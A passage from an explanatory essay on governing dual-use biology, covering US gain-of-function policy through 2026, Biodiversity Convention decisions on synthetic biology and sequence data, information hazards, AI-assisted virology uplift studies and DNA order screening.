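Verification might expose a secret weapons programme, but it would do little about an openly published experiment with a peaceful purpose. Better scientific review is more relevant to dual-use research because it could identify a worrying line of work before the results reach a journal, though national governments would still have to act on the warning.

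BWC members returned to these subjects in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. At the end of 2024 the group failed to agree on new arrangements for scientific review and international cooperation. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

### American policy since 2014

No binding international rule limits risky experiments, so national governments decide whether to allow them. The United States has changed its approach several times. In October 2014 it paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. In 2024 the government combined its rules on dual-use research of concern and on enhanced pandemic pathogens into one policy.

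That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for new rules. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, more than fourteen months after the order. The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called it the first explicit prohibition of such research across the government.

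The ban has two conditions. First, the work must aim to produce one of seven outcomes, actually produce it, or carry a substantial risk of doing so:

- making an agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making an agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable, transmissible or easy to spread
- changing the hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a host population more susceptible
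- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Second, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Research that might meet this definition can still receive funding, but a single independent body must first review it and make sure that it does not meet the definition.

The ferret experiments would almost certainly fall under the ban today, since they aimed to make a virus more transmissible. Federally funded scientists must also keep assessing their work, and if a result may meet the definition, they must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. This would apply to a team that unexpectedly produced something like the lethal mousepox strain. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

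Much of the responsibility remains with scientists and their institutions. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and an official at the institution must certify the application. Institutions that support potentially dangerous work need a review group of at least five people with relevant expertise. The independent body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises no concern. The system starts before funding and continues during the work, like the arrangements Rhodes favoured in 2018.

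The definition is the weak point. Earlier American rules relied more on lists of agents, which were easy to apply but could leave out a new danger. The new policy covers any biological agent, so scientists have to judge how serious the consequences might be. Under a footnote, they should also weigh the harm against possible benefits for medicines and vaccines, but it is hard to tell in advance how much benefit would exempt a project from the ban.

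Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, quotes two American critics of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist, says it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The report also says agencies paused forty projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which usually spreads slowly and is treatable. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning useful work.

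Projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until NIH has its own requirements in place, according to its notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy gave the government 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to create the review body, and gave funders 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own arrangements.

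The NIH is also rewriting the biosafety guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them beyond genetic engineering to all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. Under the draft, according to an NIH comparison (2026), institutions would have to report any incident, including potential exposures, in their two highest-containment types of laboratory. They would also need the agency to approve a written promise of compliance every four years. The public could comment until 19 October.

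American funding rules also affect laboratories abroad. The U.S. Government policy bars federal money for life-science research in "countries of concern" and requires funders to check that institutions in other foreign countries meet American oversight standards. This gives foreign laboratories that want American money a reason to improve, though less of one if they can find another funder. The ban does not yet cover privately funded research, even within the United States. A government working group is to consider what to do about that, but stopping all such work would require new legislation.

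## How should synthetic biology be overseen?

Most controls on dangerous biology apply to physical things. Laboratories lock up their pathogens, couriers need permits to carry them, and customs officers can stop a package. Synthetic biology weakens these controls because researchers can send a genetic sequence as a computer file, and the receiving laboratory can turn it back into DNA. In 2002, American researchers reported making poliovirus from its published sequence, using DNA they had bought by post.

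Warmbrod (2023), in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, says the Biological Weapons Convention was designed for agents found in nature, whereas reading, writing and editing DNA has since become cheap and common. But the treaty's ban covers biological agents whatever their origin or method of production, including a weapon built from a file of a DNA sequence. The difficulty is practical, because permits and locked freezers restrict access to physical samples but don't stop someone from obtaining the file.

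Rhodes told the Future of Life Institute that most regulation deals with materials, and that governments had begun to discuss how to handle the digital side of biology. She did not oppose rules on sequence data, but said that anyone writing them would need to know how the information flows, how valuable it is to scientists and whether some of it has to stay open. She was wary that rules "might enclose" the information, which was one reason she wanted scientists to help write them.

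### Information as a hazard

Rhodes's 2020 talk to British Pugwash included a stronger case for restriction. She quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. She also cited a 2019 paper by Gregory Lewis and others, who argue that information is increasingly the main security concern in biotechnology and that existing security methods handle it badly. Information is harder to contain than a dangerous sample, which a laboratory can destroy, because nobody can recall a file once people have copied it.

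Bostrom's information hazards include usable data, but a general idea can also be dangerous without the details, and so can a warning that draws attention to a danger people had overlooked. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Rhodes did not say how to reconcile this argument with her worry about enclosure. Warmbrod describes how scientists rapidly shared sequences of the COVID-19 virus during the pandemic to track its spread and guide policy. Requiring permission for each sequence would have slowed them down. Restricting a handful of especially dangerous results would hinder science much less than restricting whole databases, but somebody would still have to choose which ones, and a published list of forbidden results would attract attention.

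### How the biodiversity convention took up the subject

In her chapter for Whitby and colleagues, Rhodes describes eight steps by which synthetic biology reached the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty on protecting living things and sharing the benefits of using them.

1. Synthetic biology became more prominent as several areas of science and technology converged.
2. Academies, funders, journals and campaign groups asked whether existing rules covered it well enough.
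3. National policymakers noticed, and told their representatives to raise it at the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body.
4. The conference asked its scientific advisory body whether synthetic biology was a "new and emerging issue" that it should study further.
5. The convention's secretariat wrote background papers, consulted on them, revised them and consulted again.
6. States, scientific groups, academies and campaigners sent in comments and information.
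7. The advisory body recommended a precautionary approach while a more robust analysis took place.
8. The conference adopted a revised version of this decision and set up a temporary expert group.

Scientists and campaigners could take part at several of these steps. The expert group's terms of reference under the Convention on Biological Diversity also required it to include indigenous and local communities. A professor could try to influence the result without being a diplomat, but had to know that a consultation was open.

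The conference took the last step in 2014. *Synthetic Biology and the CBD* (2016), a briefing by the International Civil Society Working Group on Synthetic Biology, a coalition of campaign groups, calls the decision a landmark because it emphasised precaution, regulation and the assessment of risks and social effects. In practice the decision was quite weak, because the conference "urged" its members to be cautious and left each government to decide what caution required. The United States, which has a very large biotechnology industry, has never joined the convention.

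### What the convention has decided since

In 2016 the conference noted that its advice could also apply to some organisms with gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread themselves. Developers of gene drives had asked regulators for guidance. The text of the conference's decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, also acknowledges a working definition of the field as "a further development and new dimension of modern biotechnology".

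Members agreed in 2018 that they needed regular horizon scanning, or looking for important developments before they arrive, and set up a process for it in 2022. In *COP16*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) report that the 2024 conference in Colombia did not explicitly continue the process. They call the decision "disappointingly hollow", although assessment continued on a smaller scale through a new expert group.

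That group met in Montreal in May 2026. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), the group's job included identifying the field's benefits and the good and bad effects of the newest technology. It chose five priority topics, including artificial intelligence and computational biology. Third World Network reports a proposal for another expert group to assess these topics.

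Governments were also negotiating a plan to help countries build skills, obtain technology and share knowledge. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) argues that the plan should also cover biosecurity, regulation and liability for damage. This seems sensible, since a country that receives new technology also needs people who can judge its risks. But the August draft decision, published in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), shows that governments had not agreed whether to adopt the plan or only take note of it, or whether to call it voluntary.

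The next conference, in Yerevan, ended on 31 October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology among the subjects of the conference's nearly fifty decisions. Twelve years after the call for precaution, governments had gone into the meeting arguing about a plan for training and technology, no version of which would have limited any experiment.

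### Paying for sequence data

The convention has gone further on sequence data, for reasons of fairness rather than security. Countries can demand a share of the benefits when a foreign company takes a plant or microbe from their territory, but a company can avoid this by downloading the sequence and rebuilding the DNA. GMWatch's *Four steps forward one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* reports that campaigners raised the problem as "digital biopiracy" in 2016, and that some rich countries with large biotechnology industries tried to keep it off the agenda.

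At the 2024 conference, governments agreed on the Cali Fund. Large companies that profit from sequence data are supposed to contribute a small share of their profits or revenue, but the convention cannot make them pay. Scientists do not have to negotiate with a country each time they use a sequence, so this approach largely avoids the enclosure that worried Rhodes. However, the fund has raised very little money and was nearly empty two years later, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

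The empty fund is an example of the unkept promises Rhodes warned about in 2020, and it strengthens the case for tighter control. In its *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (2026), the CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, demanded that provider countries and indigenous peoples have a real say in how sequence data is "generated, accessed, governed and used". If companies will not pay voluntarily for open data, more governments may close it.

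### Two horizon scans

Rhodes also worked with many co-authors on two horizon scans in the journal *eLife*, which aimed to spot problems in biological engineering early. Bonnie Wintle led the first, in 2017, and Luke Kemp led the second, in 2020.

In these exercises, experts propose issues, score them privately, discuss them as a group and then score them again. Private scoring makes it harder for one confident person to sway the others. The 2017 group, drawn mainly from Britain and the United States, started with seventy issues and kept twenty. It looked for developments that were new, could matter globally and were not yet well known outside the field. The 2020 scan had thirty-eight participants from a wider range of countries and also kept twenty.

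Most of the issues concerned medicine, farming, industry or the environment. The security issues in 2017 included growing military investment in the field, the use of engineered organisms to make illegal drugs, and corporate espionage. They also included the overlap between computer security and automated biology, which Rhodes presented to British Pugwash. Someone might tamper with a digital sequence so that researchers unknowingly made something harmful, or sabotage vaccine production by attacking a database. In 2020 the group listed the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain and the regulation of DNA databases.

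The lists record what the groups scored highest, so they do not show what Rhodes herself thought most urgent. Regulators can use a scan to decide where to look, but not to forecast how likely the harm is. No scoring system will correct for blind spots the experts share.

### Do new tools let more people do harm?

Much of the worry about synthetic biology depends on the idea that it makes biological weapons easier to build. Rhodes shares some of this concern, and told the Future of Life Institute that scientists should consider how trends in technology might give more people access to such weapons. Her slides for British Pugwash quoted one assessment that recent advances could help with almost every step of a weapons programme, but also another that anyone who wanted to misuse the most advanced techniques would probably still need the resources of a state, though this could change.

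Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, think the danger from terrorists is exaggerated, mainly because making weapons takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, often beside an expert, and cannot get from a paper. Weapons programmes also need different teams to cooperate at each stage, and studies of American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes found that organisational problems held them back. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to develop biological weapons and failed.

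They also argue that institutions change their account of skill when it suits them. At a workshop they organised, a synthetic biologist made the field sound revolutionary by saying that engineering methods would remove many of the old difficulties. After this alarmed security experts, another synthetic biologist made the field sound safe by comparing it to aircraft manufacturing, where standard parts have not enabled ordinary people to build an airliner. Security organisations have an interest too, because they exist to manage the threat.

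This convincingly explains why people might exaggerate, but it does not establish how difficult the work is. People with a motive to overstate a danger can still be right about it, and scholars who study tacit knowledge have their own reasons to stress its importance. Marris and colleagues accept that the beliefs they criticise contain some truth. On Twitter in 2014, the synthetic biologist Drew Endy asked Marris what fraction of teams in a student competition could rebuild a virus if the rules allowed it. She thought none could, and he called that wishful thinking.

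In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its collaborators published a test of practical problem-solving in virology, with questions hard to answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. Chatbots can now provide at least some of the know-how that people once had to get from a colleague.

Advice does not necessarily give a novice laboratory skill, though. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to virology. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the trial was too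 small to show whether the AI models had helped.

The trial supports Marris and colleagues' view of novices, at least with the models of mid-2025. Today's models are much stronger, so a new trial could turn out differently. The existing trial also provides little evidence about people with some scientific training, who already have the basic skills and may need only good advice on a particular problem. New tools probably help these people most, and they far outnumber experts in biological weapons.

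### Screening orders for DNA

A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. Marris and colleagues describe how two industry groups wrote competing rules for this in 2008 and 2009. The groups disagreed about whether a fixed list of sequences could replace human experts. A list is cheap and easy to automate, but it will be incomplete, and the same gene may be dangerous in some settings but not others. One company's chief executive first told an American presidential commission that the software gave "very clear cut results", then admitted under questioning that there were grey areas.

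In 2010 the US government issued voluntary guidance, which was weaker than the companies' own rules. A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. President Trump's May 2025 order on gain-of-function research also told officials to revise or replace this framework within ninety days, but they missed the deadline. The framework covered only federally funded buyers, so a supplier could still skip screening if it was willing to lose their business. Senators from both parties introduced a bill in early 2026 that would legally require screening.

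Britain published guidance in October 2024 that asked suppliers to screen orders and customers but did not compel them. The European Commission went furthest in its proposed Biotech Act of December 2025, which would make screening compulsory for companies selling in the European Union. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. A common legal duty would help careful companies, which otherwise pay for screening while less careful rivals can offer faster and cheaper service.

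Screening also fits Rhodes's concern about openness better than most restrictions on data would, because scientists can still read and share sequences and only orders for physical DNA are checked. But it is a modest safeguard. Marris and colleagues point out that screening is designed to keep outsiders away from dangerous material, while the American authorities attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Ivins worked with anthrax, so he had no need to order its DNA.
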